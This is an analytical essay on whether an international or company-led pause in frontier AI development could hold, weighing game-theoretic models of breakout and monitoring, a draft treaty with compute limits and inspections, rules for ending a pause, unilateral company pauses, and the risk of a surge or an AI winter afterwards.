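| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader's secret progress also speeds up as compute grows | 12.4 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
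| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Halving the cost of monitoring helps most. The planned pause in the example is 36 months, and month 31.8 is the point after which a breakout could no longer succeed before the scheduled restart.

Under matched safety research, the follower commits to doing as much safety work as the leader, and inspectors check that it does. In the model, this cuts the risk of catastrophe after a 36-month pause by about a third. That makes cooperation more attractive relative to cheating, so both countries would accept a critical window of 5.44 months instead of 6.89.

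The agreement is harder to sustain when the countries are more evenly matched. A follower that is six months behind but has the leader's compute could catch up in 4.4 months through its own research, which is too fast for the monitoring that either side would pay for. If that monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could at least begin. For two countries at the same level of capability, Gan instead asks how large a lead a cheater would need for it to be decisive. The pause holds until month 12.4 if that lead is 12 months of full-speed progress, but it never starts if six months is enough.

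How long a pause lasts also depends on how dangerous a race is assumed to be. Gan's scores assume milder risks than the AI scenario behind the model, in which racing leads to catastrophe 80% of the time. If the model uses that figure, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout by racing. The follower knows this, so at first no amount of monitoring deters it from breaking out. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly and the threat to restart more believable, and both countries would keep the pause only between months 6.1 and 10.4. In a less dangerous version of the scenario, cooperation is worth so little that the agreement lasts about three days.

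The value of a successful breakout is also uncertain. In the example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the halted leader. But if the leader then restarts on schedule, it still reaches the second milestone first, in month 39.6. A breakout would therefore be decisive only if a country could use a temporary lead for something that matters, such as a military advantage.

Too many of the inputs are open to dispute to treat 18.9 months as a forecast. The most robust result is that the time to respond shrinks whenever compute grows during a pause. This holds in every version of the example that starts with any time to respond.

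### Could Plan A's pause last five years?

In Gan's model, longer pauses make catastrophe much less likely. The chance is 80% if the two countries race, 27% after a 12-month pause that both keep, 7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36. These figures hold only if the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other country's AI. Otherwise, a 24-month pause still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe, because the other country eventually completes its own risky development.

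None of the dates in Gan's main examples comes close to five years. Gan does not calculate a pause of that length, but the same equations imply that by the end of it, a cheating follower could catch up in little more than a month. Monitoring would then have to cost roughly a sixth of the assumed amount for both countries to keep paying for it.

The window would probably be even shorter under Plan A than in the example. In the example, the leader stops at the first milestone, before AI has improved research much. Under Plan A, the pause would come at roughly the second, where the same compute produces ten times as much progress. Because research under Plan A is public, the countries would also enter the pause as near equals. On the other hand, the threat to destroy a cheater's data centres could work faster than restarting a rival programme, and safety research would have years to make cooperation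 more valuable.

### A treaty that limits training and research

Governments can choose to limit the growth of compute during a pause. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would allow this. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that thinks AI companies are not on track to align superintelligence before they build it. The United States and China would lead the agreement, other countries would join, and it could last for decades.

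The treaty would limit training runs by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. It would ban any run above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods on an approved list. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models, since their owners could otherwise keep improving them.

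To enforce these limits, governments would have 120 days to find every sizeable group of AI chips and bring it into a declared facility. The cut-off is the equivalent of 16 H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A group that small would take about a week to reach the lower training limit but two years to reach the upper one. Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models.

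Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. They could install cameras, measure electricity use and rerun a sample of the operators' declared work. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training a model needs far more communication between chips than running one does.

The treaty would also ban research on more capable or more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, on methods for spreading training across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis could continue. To check compliance, officials would interview former AI researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. This may be more practical than it sounds, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff.

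If someone broke the rules, the other countries would usually begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage a project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Members would promise not to retaliate against a proportionate attack. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large AI clusters.

The draft treaty lets a country request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours, but the United States and China must both approve the inspection. This looks like a weakness, because either could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries gather their own intelligence and by offering asylum to whistleblowers.

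### What if compute stopped growing?

In Gan's model, catch-up time falls during a pause only because compute keeps growing. If compute stopped growing, the follower would still need at least 12 months to catch up in year five, and the agreement would not expire, whether at month 18.9 or later. If compute doubled every two years instead of every six months, the agreement would remain workable for a little over five years, according to a rough extension of Gan's equations. A limit on new chips might therefore allow a pause to last as long as Plan A's instead of ending in its second year.

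The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would allow such a limit but not require it. Factories could continue making AI chips as long as inspectors tracked each chip to a declared facility. The United States and China could jointly cap annual production at enough to replace old chips and expand modestly. This optional clause may be one of the most important in the treaty for a long pause, but the chip industry would have strong reasons to oppose it.

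A stricter approach would destroy the existing chips and the factories that make them, as one version of Plan S would. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild what it would need for a breakout. They decided against this approach because it would deprive people of the benefits of existing AI, and because they expect inspectors to be able to track the chips.

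### Better algorithms and secret sites

Even with a fixed number of chips, a secret project would get easier if researchers found ways to do more with each one. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. That is like compute doubling every seven and a half months, so limiting chips but not research would slow Gan's clock only a little.

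Efficiency improvements would also make cheating harder to find, because a project would need fewer chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily spot a data centre with 100,000 H100s and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult. If efficiency tripled each year, a project that needs 10,000 chips at the start of a pause would need about 40 after five years.

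The ban on research is supposed to stop this, but it is probably the hardest part of the treaty to verify. A handful of people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach without attracting attention. Progress can also come in jumps, which would give inspectors little warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was equivalent to about two years of ordinary improvement. A different kind of AI might not need large numbers of specialised chips.

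Governments might also hide chips before the agreement began. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state facilities probably did not exist yet, but warned that governments might build them as they came to see AI as strategically important. Sales records and whistleblowers could expose some hidden stocks. Chips made by China's own industry are harder to trace because they don't pass through the few foreign companies that supply most of the world's AI chips.

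Inspectors face a further problem if existing AI can do AI research. The treaty mostly restricts training, on the assumption that running the models of August 2025 would not advance the field much. That assumption is less safe now. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to prepare to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. If governments paused after AI had become good at research, inspectors would have to know what existing models were working on as well as whether anyone was training a new one.

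### How far ahead is the United States?

The latest estimates put Chinese models several months behind American ones. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months because of export controls, problems with Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Nine months is within Amodei's range of six to twelve months at most. Kyle Chan told a House committee that the best Chinese models were behind by "several months or more".

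Other reports suggest a closer race. In September, the Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that the gap was closing. A month later, the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance difference at about 3%, the smallest on record. This doesn't necessarily contradict a lag of six to nine months, since models released months apart can have similar test scores. Gan's six-month lag seems reasonable for late 2026, though perhaps slightly short.

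The American advantage in compute looks larger. Anthropic calls the lead held by democracies "substantial". AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which predates the events of 2026, estimated that China had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, as much as Google alone, and that the United States had about five times China's share. China's models were closer to American ones than you would expect from that gap, partly because American companies divided their country's compute among themselves. A secret national project in China could concentrate the country's compute.

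Given these compute figures, Gan's main example seems to underestimate China. The follower's own research in that example is equivalent to what 1.7% of the leader's compute would support. Gan also tries a follower whose own research corresponds to about 18% of the leader's compute, which is much closer to the five-to-one ratio. At the start, this follower would need 7.6 months to catch up, and the agreement stops being worthwhile after two and a half months. This case may be too pessimistic because China could not secretly use all of its chips for one project, but the true figure could easily be well below 18.9 months.

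Much depends on how China has kept up so far. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate China's homegrown capability from what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. They ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. If China has relied mostly on American progress, it would slow down too once there were no new American models to learn from. If it could advance nearly as fast on its own, a six-month lead would give the United States much less time to respond.

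### Countries that don't sign

Competition from other countries could also end a pause between the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, China would catch up in about six months. If both paused but did nothing about other countries, they expect the next closest developer to reach the frontier in "a couple of years". Getting from there to superintelligence might take much longer, but the United States and China would already be under pressure to restart.

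Two years is a little longer than the pause in Gan's main example and much shorter than the one in Plan A. So if the two governments solved the problem of trusting each other, outsiders could become the main limit on how long the pause lasts. Gan's model can't be used to predict how outsiders would respond because it includes only two countries.

Scher and colleagues would encourage countries to join by giving members access to AI chips, and would deny chips and chip-making equipment to countries that refused. That threat would have some force because most of the world's AI chips depend on a few suppliers. A country that had already accumulated chips, or had another source for them, would be harder to stop, and the treaty's provisions on sabotage and air strikes would matter most in such cases.

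### Can verification stand in for trust?

Many people doubt that the two countries trust each other enough to begin a pause. Chinese critics called the American companies' pacing proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought a slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than Cold War nuclear treaties.

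Muhammad Amir, a security researcher at Deakin University, develops the objection in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. Each government would have to give up an advantage today without knowing whether its rival had done the same. He argues that inspectors can examine the rare materials and large facilities that nuclear weapons require, but AI depends on data, algorithms and talent spread across the world. He points out that when Washington restricted chip exports, China produced its own advanced chips within a year. Amir would rather pursue limits that benefit a country whether or not its rival adopts them, such as keeping humans in control of lethal force and maintaining crisis hotlines.

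Verification is meant for countries that do not trust each other. In June, Anthropic was already making verification a condition of any real pause, according to CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). Scher and colleagues designed their treaty assuming that each government would suspect the other of hiding chips. American and Chinese inspectors would see the facilities for themselves, and each government would form its own judgement.

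Amir is right that inspectors cannot examine an algorithm as they would a reactor, but the largest training runs still need thousands of specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and buildings that satellites can see. His example of export controls is weaker evidence against a treaty than it seems, because China never agreed to those controls. Under a treaty, it would have accepted inspections in return for the same restraint from the United States.

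However, Gan does not consider that inspectors who learn enough to confirm that a data centre is following the rules may also learn military or commercial secrets, and that a government might refuse them entry for that reason alone. Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public. In practice, an accusation might rest on intelligence that one side would not share and the other would deny.

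Better technology could reduce some of these problems. Scher and colleagues estimate that chips able to report securely on their own use, without inspectors permanently on site, would take two to five years to develop, and making or retrofitting enough of them would take more time. The Institute for Progress recommends using the existing US-China dialogue on AI to begin preparing verification measures. This work would be useful even before either government decides to pause, because in Gan's example, governments that began a pause with expensive monitoring would have less than two years to make it cheaper.

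## Who would decide when a pause ends?

Inspectors could keep countries from cheating during a pause, but governments would still need a way to decide when it ends. If they disagree, much depends on the treaty's rules. If the treaty expires on a set date unless its members renew it, one major country can end the pause by refusing to renew, but one country can prolong the pause indefinitely if every member must agree to lift the limits.

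In a July 2026 paper comparing ways to end an AI agreement, Finke writes that most proposals focus on the limits and include little about how the agreement would end. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the compute used in any training run. Members would raise the cap in steps as they met the conditions for doing so, and a high enough cap would effectively end the agreement. He also assumes that members could not switch off one another's chips, so a country that broke the agreement would mostly risk its reputation. A government that disliked the terms for ending the pause might therefore ignore them.

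### What earlier treaties left out

Finke examined how countries can end or leave several arms-control and environmental treaties, including the Washington Naval Treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement. None of these treaties states when its purpose would count as fulfilled. They mainly set out how long they last and how a dissatisfied country can leave.

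Several arms treaties let a country withdraw if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. In practice, the country that wants to leave decides whether this has happened. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited missile defences since 1972. North Korea used one to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many governments still don't accept that its withdrawal was valid.

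The lack of an end condition hardly matters for some treaties, such as the ban on biological weapons, because few people expect those weapons to become safe enough to permit. But most supporters of an AI pause want development to resume one day, so they need a way to tell when it should. The whaling moratorium is a warning to them, because quotas stayed at zero even after its scientists finished their main task.

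### Four criteria and seven options

Finke judges each way of ending a pause by four criteria, which he ranks in this order:

1. Accuracy: members would meet the condition only if the danger had really fallen, even with companies trying to satisfy it on paper and other groups trying to prolong the pause.
2. Preservation of sovereignty: a government could still leave if its view of the risks and benefits changed.
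3. Verifiability: members could agree on whether they had met the condition.
4. Precedent: similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

The ranking assumes that governments fear advanced AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less worried governments would probably give more weight to the last three.

| How the pause would end | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
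|---|---|---|---|---|
| No end condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed term | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that members set later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

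These ratings are Finke's own judgements. He rates the precedent for having no end condition inconsistently, as medium in his summary but low in his discussion.

Preparedness, the only option with high accuracy, includes expert consensus and technical milestones. A council of experts could estimate the chance of human extinction over, say, the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. But governments might be more or less cautious than the council, or care more about unemployment. They would be reluctant to let it overrule them.

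The council could instead judge narrower questions, such as whether researchers can prove that a system will stay within certain limits, or can identify all the concepts behind its outputs. It could also judge whether a system withstands attempts to make it produce harmful material. Finke describes a test in which paid testers spent a total of 3,000 hours on a system and none defeated it on all ten harmful tasks. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people defeated it on all ten within five days. A government that had relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too soon.

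An absence of incidents is easier to check. One database counted 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. But anyone who wanted to prolong the pause could cause an incident on purpose. A good safety record with existing models is also weak evidence that much stronger ones would be safe.

Under the global-project option, the limits would loosen once countries had created a single, jointly monitored project to develop frontier AI. Its researchers could take their time because they would have no competitors, but they would still have to decide when it was safe to continue. If the agreement required a particular country to take part, that country could prolong the pause by staying out.

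### Five years first, conditions later

Finke recommends combining a fixed term with conditions that members set later. The first phase would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the restrictions, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. These conditions would need members' approval. If members could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

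Finke adapted this from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research before they were ready to accept binding limits. The limits came two years later in the Montreal Protocol. AI develops too fast for that order, so he would impose the limits at once and leave only the conditions for later. Five years under a cap would also show how the cap affected safety research, which should help the organisation write better conditions.

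*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, examines why governments might want a fixed term, using a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. Governments were more likely to choose a limited term when they were unsure how an agreement would turn out, and when they were more averse to risk. In 1968, for example, some countries without nuclear weapons did not want to rule them out forever, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a term of 25 years. Its members made it permanent in 1995. Koremenos and Nau, whom Finke cites, discuss the right to withdraw as a similar incentive to join. This research concerns why governments choose such clauses, so it doesn't show that agreements with a fixed term or an exit hold together better.

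A fixed term's weakness is that everyone knows when it ends. Companies that expected no renewal could spend the last year or two preparing for a surge, much as Britain was ready to begin two battleships the day after the naval limits lapsed. If compute kept doubling every six months, as in Gan's main example, companies would finish a five-year term with about a thousand times as much as they had at the start. Finke notes that governments might need to extend the limits to cover such preparations, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. Lobbyists could also organise around the deadline.

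His own recommendation has some of this weakness. An extension needs agreement, so a country that wanted to restart could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extra two years and wait for the treaty to end. He suggests letting a chosen subset of members approve the conditions, which would prevent a small country from blocking them. This would do little to stop the United States or China from blocking them, since the pause would hardly be worth keeping if either left. Keeping the old cap in force until members agreed on new conditions might be a better safeguard, but it would make governments more wary of joining.

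That problem is worst for an open-ended pause. Under the general law of treaties, members of an agreement without an exit clause can usually leave only if everyone consents, or if the parties clearly meant to allow it. Governments whose views on AI change every few months may not want to commit themselves that firmly. The law makes an exception for a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. Finke thinks the most likely example would be a country outside the agreement suddenly gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members. So a member might still be able to leave without an exit clause, and the members might then dispute whether it had used this exception legitimately.

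### Why four months' notice?

The same fear of an outsider explains Finke's four-month notice period for withdrawal. He imagines a country that never joined, and was once far behind, getting enough chips to train a model at the agreement's limit and starting to build a data centre. Members would want to be free of the limits before that country finished building. The fastest current plan for a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, but the fastest any developer has completed a frontier data centre is about four, so Finke chose four. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, he would leave out the right to withdraw.

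Scher and colleagues were more worried about a member leaving in order to race, and their draft treaty requires 12 months' notice. That seems safer if nearly every capable country has joined, because Finke's four months would give the others little time to talk a major power out of leaving. Finke's shorter notice period makes more sense if a serious competitor remains outside.

### 2040 or the next century?

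Plan A's restart in 2040 depends on governments trusting their AIs enough to let the AIs help build their own successors. This is close to Finke's preparedness option, and it has the same problem: someone must decide how much confidence is enough. Plan A's pause lasts five years, only slightly longer than a US presidential term, so some of the leaders who began it could still be in office when it ended.

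Matolcsi would set a date much further away. For the unipolar world he expects, he suggests rules such as resuming the scaling of AI after 100 years and sending out the first ship to colonise space after 200. This would happen by default unless 80% of the population voted against it when the deadline came. (He presumably means 80% of votes, since counting children and non-voters would put the threshold almost out of reach.)

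The rule is meant to stop humanity from stagnating. Development would resume even if 79% of voters wanted to continue the pause. The whaling commission's three-quarters rule, by contrast, favours keeping the ban. A default so favourable to restarting is surprising from someone who considers a rush to superintelligence more dangerous than stagnation.

It may also be unnecessary. Grace (2026) argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* that if society stopped AI development, it would be unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time. If the technology is as valuable as its supporters believe, people will not forget about it. If she is right, an ordinary majority vote every ten or twenty years would probably be enough to prevent permanent stagnation, and would let people continue the pause if they still thought it wise.

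One practical advantage of a date 100 years away, rather than Finke's five, is that no company would stockpile chips or keep a frontier team together for the restart. The surge problem would therefore disappear for most of the pause, but it would return in the last few years, and governments would then have to deal with it using institutions that nobody today can design.

### Should one company stop first?

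Companies could pause before governments agree on anything, and in November 2026 several writers argued about whether they should. The dispute began with *Against SURA*, in which the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) criticised the view that a company worried about AI should "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", whatever its competitors do. Alexander's first choice is a global pause, ideally lasting decades, but he argues that a careful company that stops alone gives up its influence if the race continues.

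As a fallback, he wants the leading safety-minded companies to stay ahead and then pause together just short of superintelligence. During the pause, they would use their most advanced AIs for alignment research. Just before a less careful competitor caught up, they would release a system they hoped was safe. He calls this Plan C, although it combines several of the AI Futures Project's less cooperative plans. The pause would last as long as the companies' joint lead, so their competitors would in effect decide when it ended.

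That might not be long. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use in this way. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, also objects to the plan on moral grounds. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), he thinks it is functionally the same as the openly nationalistic case for racing, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys speed up so that others will not get there first.

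In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) argued that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too. It defines the pause to suit its own teams and offers to work with other companies and governments to strengthen that definition. Researchers keep their jobs and move to alignment or product work. If the pause does not lead others to stop, the company resumes training.

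The two men differ partly over whether the companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Martin believes they do, which would mean that a company that stops first only helps its competitors. Irving had rejected that description in August, in remarks that Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Irving thought the danger had become so great that it was no longer rational for anyone at a frontier company to work on capabilities, and that one company stopping would make it easier for others to follow. He added that this depended on how dangerous the situation was. Mowshowitz did not yet agree but was less sure than two weeks before.

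Irving also doubts that getting companies to promise "we will pause if you do" is easier than persuading one to go first. Such promises require a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its competitors' intentions, which companies rarely do. This is a good point, but the same ambiguity would make his own pause harder to end. If a competitor halted its largest training run but continued its smaller ones, or promised to stop in three months, the company that paused first would have to decide whether that counted as following its lead.

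### What a failed pause would achieve

Decker (2026) sides with Alexander in *Three Points About AI Safety*. He argues that if the leading companies paused now, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.) His argument is stronger against an indefinite pause than against Irving's plan, under which the company could resume before it lost its lead.

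Suppose a company is three months ahead and pauses alone, while its competitors continue at the same speed. If it pauses for two months, it still reaches the next dangerous level of capability first, but two months later than it would have. If it pauses for six months, a competitor gets there first, only three months later than the company would have. So a pause that nobody follows can't delay that level by more than the company's lead, unless its competitors also slow down because they had been learning from its models.

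If CA23 is right about Anthropic's lead, a failed pause would therefore produce less than a month of delay. Most of the value would come from the chance that others joined. For example, a 10% chance that one company's decision led all the others to stop for a year would by itself add an average of a little over a month of delay. The company would have to weigh that benefit against the harm of losing some or all of its lead to a less careful competitor.

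In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Alexander that a global pause is unlikely and that people should prepare for a world without one. But Mowshowitz expects that reasonable efforts to get companies to stop would help on balance, even if the race continues. The two disagree less than the titles suggest. In a later reply, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander again ranked a pause by everyone first and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second.

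### Can such a pause end and still count as restraint?

Irving's plan can work only if competitors believe that the company has stopped and that it will start again unless they stop too. They have no reason to respond if they doubt that it has stopped, and they may prefer to carry on and take its customers if they doubt that it will restart.

The threat to resume is fairly easy to believe, because the company would still have its chips and most of its researchers, but proving that it has stopped is harder. In an exchange over an earlier pause proposal, David Manheim called a unilateral halt "not credible without assurances". Bensinger thought this too strong in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post raised the same doubt about Anthropic's six-week delay, asking whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent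 those weeks on later stages of training anyway. The outside evaluators Anthropic has promised to admit could help answer such questions.

Companies also tend to keep the right to decide whether their own conditions have been met. In 2025 OpenAI promised that if its AI reached a "critical" level of capability, it would halt further development until it had strong safeguards. In August 2026 it decided that its Astra model had reached that level. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI locked the model down and took extra precautions, but was not interested in an extended pause and still hoped to release Astra soon. OpenAI may have believed these precautions satisfied its promise, but outsiders had no power to overrule it.

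Whether a conditional pause is restraint depends on why it ends. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, defines capability restraint as the ability to steer and restrain AI development when safety requires it. A company would meet that standard if it stopped for two months, fixed a known problem and then resumed, but not if it resumed only because its competitors had kept going and the original danger remained. In the second case, it would have shown that it could stop and gained a little time, but it would be training again under conditions it had considered too dangerous two months earlier.

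The United States could end up in the same position if it paused first, as Lifland recommends, and its talks with China failed. The government could wait longer for an answer because its lead would be longer than any single company's. But each month of waiting during the talks would shorten that lead, so the government would still need to decide in advance what China had to do, and by when.

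## Would the race restart at once, slowly or never?

A deadline for China, or for a rival company, determines when development may resume but not how fast it would go. Critics of pausing warn both that AI development would surge afterwards and that it would never resume. These outcomes require nearly opposite conditions. A surge would require chips and ideas to accumulate while companies keep the people who can use them. Development would stagnate permanently only if the money, expertise and political will to resume it disappeared in every capable country and never returned. After a pause of a few years in which companies kept buying chips, a fast restart looks much more likely than stagnation.

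### What would pile up?

An overhang can consist of chips, algorithms or new uses for existing models. Chips pile up during a pause if companies keep buying them to serve customers. Once the pause ended, companies could switch their data centres from serving customers to research. Governments can count chips, so this is the easiest kind of overhang to measure and limit.

Better algorithms get more out of each chip. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, cites an estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that the compute needed for a given level of performance in computer vision halved roughly every nine months. (The three later founded Mechanize.) Much of this progress comes from small experiments and from ideas that researchers post online. Barnett thinks governments could stop it only by policing what people ordinarily consider free speech.

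Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, considers this one of the main barriers to restraint, because any compute that escapes the limits becomes steadily more powerful. He adds that whoever holds that compute also needs access to the best algorithms. That is a problem for Plan A, which makes all AI research public. Openness helps each country see what the others are doing, but it would also give the latest methods to anyone with a hidden data centre.

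New uses of existing models are harder to count. Programmers can give an old model better tools, a longer memory or a thousand copies of itself, and companies can reorganise around what it does well. None of this requires training a stronger model, so a pause would normally allow it. When the pause ended, researchers would have better AI assistants than they had at the start, and businesses that had built their work around AI could adopt a new model within days.

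This would be partly good preparation, but people would have adapted only to the models they had. Carlsmith worries about overhangs that harm "a civilization that hasn't adapted to built-up AI progress". Even aligned AI could cause this harm. If several years of progress arrived in a few months, people in whole occupations could lose their jobs before governments had changed any benefit rules, and attackers could use new hacking abilities before anyone had patched the software.

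### How fast could a restart be?

The figures below are rough estimates based on Gan's rule that research speed rises with the square root of compute. Gan does not report them. They cover what Gan calls the takeoff, the 18 months between the model's milestones of automated machine-learning engineering and AI better than any human scientist.

Suppose the pause begins on the first day of the takeoff. If compute doubles every six months, research speed at a given level of capability doubles every twelve. The amount of research needed to complete the takeoff stays the same, so after a pause of P months:

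takeoff = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 ÷ 2^(P/12)) months

The 1.83 is 2^1.5 − 1, the research that companies would have done in 18 months without a pause. After a 24-month pause they work four times as fast, so the sum inside the logarithm is 1 + 1.83/4, or about 1.46, and the takeoff lasts about 6.5 months.

| Length of pause | Takeoff if compute doubles every six months during the pause | Takeoff if it doubles every two years | Takeoff if it stands still |
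|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11.2 months | 16.1 months | 18 months |
| 2 years | 6.5 months | 14.4 months | 18 months |
| 3 years | 3.6 months | 12.7 months | 18 months |
| 5 years | 1.0 month | 9.9 months | 18 months |

In every column, compute goes back to doubling every six months once the pause ends.

Better algorithms could bring back much of the surge that a limit on chips prevents. If the number of chips stayed the same for two years but training efficiency tripled each year, and each gain in efficiency counted as extra chips, the takeoff would last about eight months. If the number of chips also grew, it would last about two and a half months.

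Even so, the overhang never cancels the whole delay. A two-year pause still delays the end of the takeoff by about 12.5 months, and a five-year pause by 43. The overhang can cancel at most 18 months of any pause, because the takeoff would have taken only 18 months without one. But the pace once development resumes gets much worse. After a five-year pause, evaluators and governments would have one month to deal with changes that would otherwise have taken a year and a half.

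One month is probably too short to take literally. Training a frontier model can take months, and some experiments would not go faster with more chips. The calculation also assumes that companies would immediately put half of all their compute into research, although paying customers would be using those chips by then. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would by itself rule out a one-month takeoff. However, Plan A's pause would come at the end of this stretch, and the example does not cover the step from there to superintelligence, where an overhang might matter more.

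The biggest omission is safety research, which could continue throughout the pause. In Gan's calibration, a year of it at the ordinary pace cuts the danger at every later level of capability to 36% of what it would have been. With a two-year pause, safety researchers would have 30.5 months before AI surpassed human experts, compared with 18 months without one. The last steps would then be about a third as dangerous as with no pause, even though they would come in quick succession. If safety research stopped during the pause too, researchers would have only the 6.5 months of the takeoff, and the same steps would be about 2.7 times as dangerous as with no pause.

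So a surge does not necessarily make a pause counterproductive, if safety researchers can keep making progress while the models they study stay the same. Gan assumes that a month of their work is as valuable in the fifth year as in the first. That seems optimistic, since researchers might run out of useful experiments on old models, and the most dangerous behaviour might appear only in stronger ones.

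### Would a pause bring an AI winter?

The surge depends on somebody continuing to pay for chips. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) doubts that anyone would. If AI improves mainly because companies use more compute, its progress depends only on growing investment and Moore's law, the long-run tendency of chips to get cheaper and more powerful. Investment depends on momentum, borrowing costs and market sentiment. wolajacy argues that lost momentum will be hard to regain, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter" and leaves only Moore's law to drive progress.

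An AI winter is a period when funding for AI falls sharply. Morrison (2025), writing in UnHerd, counts two since the 1970s. In the first, from about 1974 to 1980, the US defence research agency DARPA withdrew its funding for five years, and Britain's Lighthill Report found that government-funded projects had failed to meet their grander aims. Morrison dates the second to roughly 1998–2005, though most histories place its start in the late 1980s, when the market for expert systems collapsed. Both winters began because AI had disappointed its funders, whereas a pause in the late 2020s would begin because AI was working alarmingly well, and investors would know that.

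Investors might still panic. In November 2026, after the chipmaker Nvidia lost its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the market fell so far that President Trump intervened to reinstate him, according to Mowshowitz (2026, *AI #196*). wolajacy uses this episode to show how easily investors panic, and a government order to stop training stronger models would be far bigger news than a change of chief executive. But the market was still open to AI companies during the episode. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, while Nvidia was still looking for a new chief executive (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*).

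In *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage*, Cahn (2026), a venture investor, says he thinks the market was falling because spending on data centres and chips had become unsustainable, partly because AI companies and their suppliers had been funding one another's purchases. He thinks AI itself has never been in better shape, with models now good at hardware engineering and able to design chips. He invests in young AI companies, which gives him a reason to be optimistic about the technology. The distinction matters for wolajacy's argument because a pause would affect the spending and the technology very differently.

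An imaginary AI company earns $50 billion a year from customers, spends $25 billion running models for them and spends another $40 billion on research and training. It needs investors to cover the $15 billion annual loss. If a pause cut research and training to $10 billion, the company would make a profit of $15 billion and could pay for its own restart later. This works only if customers keep paying. During the pause the company would release no new models, so competitors would catch up with its old ones and prices would fall. If its revenue dropped by a third, it would make a small loss.

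Chipmakers would have a much harder time because their sales depend on growth in compute. When compute doubles every six months, customers buy as many chips in half a year as they already own. If they stopped expanding and each chip lasted five years, they would buy only a tenth as many every half-year to replace old ones. A limit on compute strict enough to prevent a surge could therefore cause a severe slump in the chip industry, even while the companies that sell access to existing models prospered.

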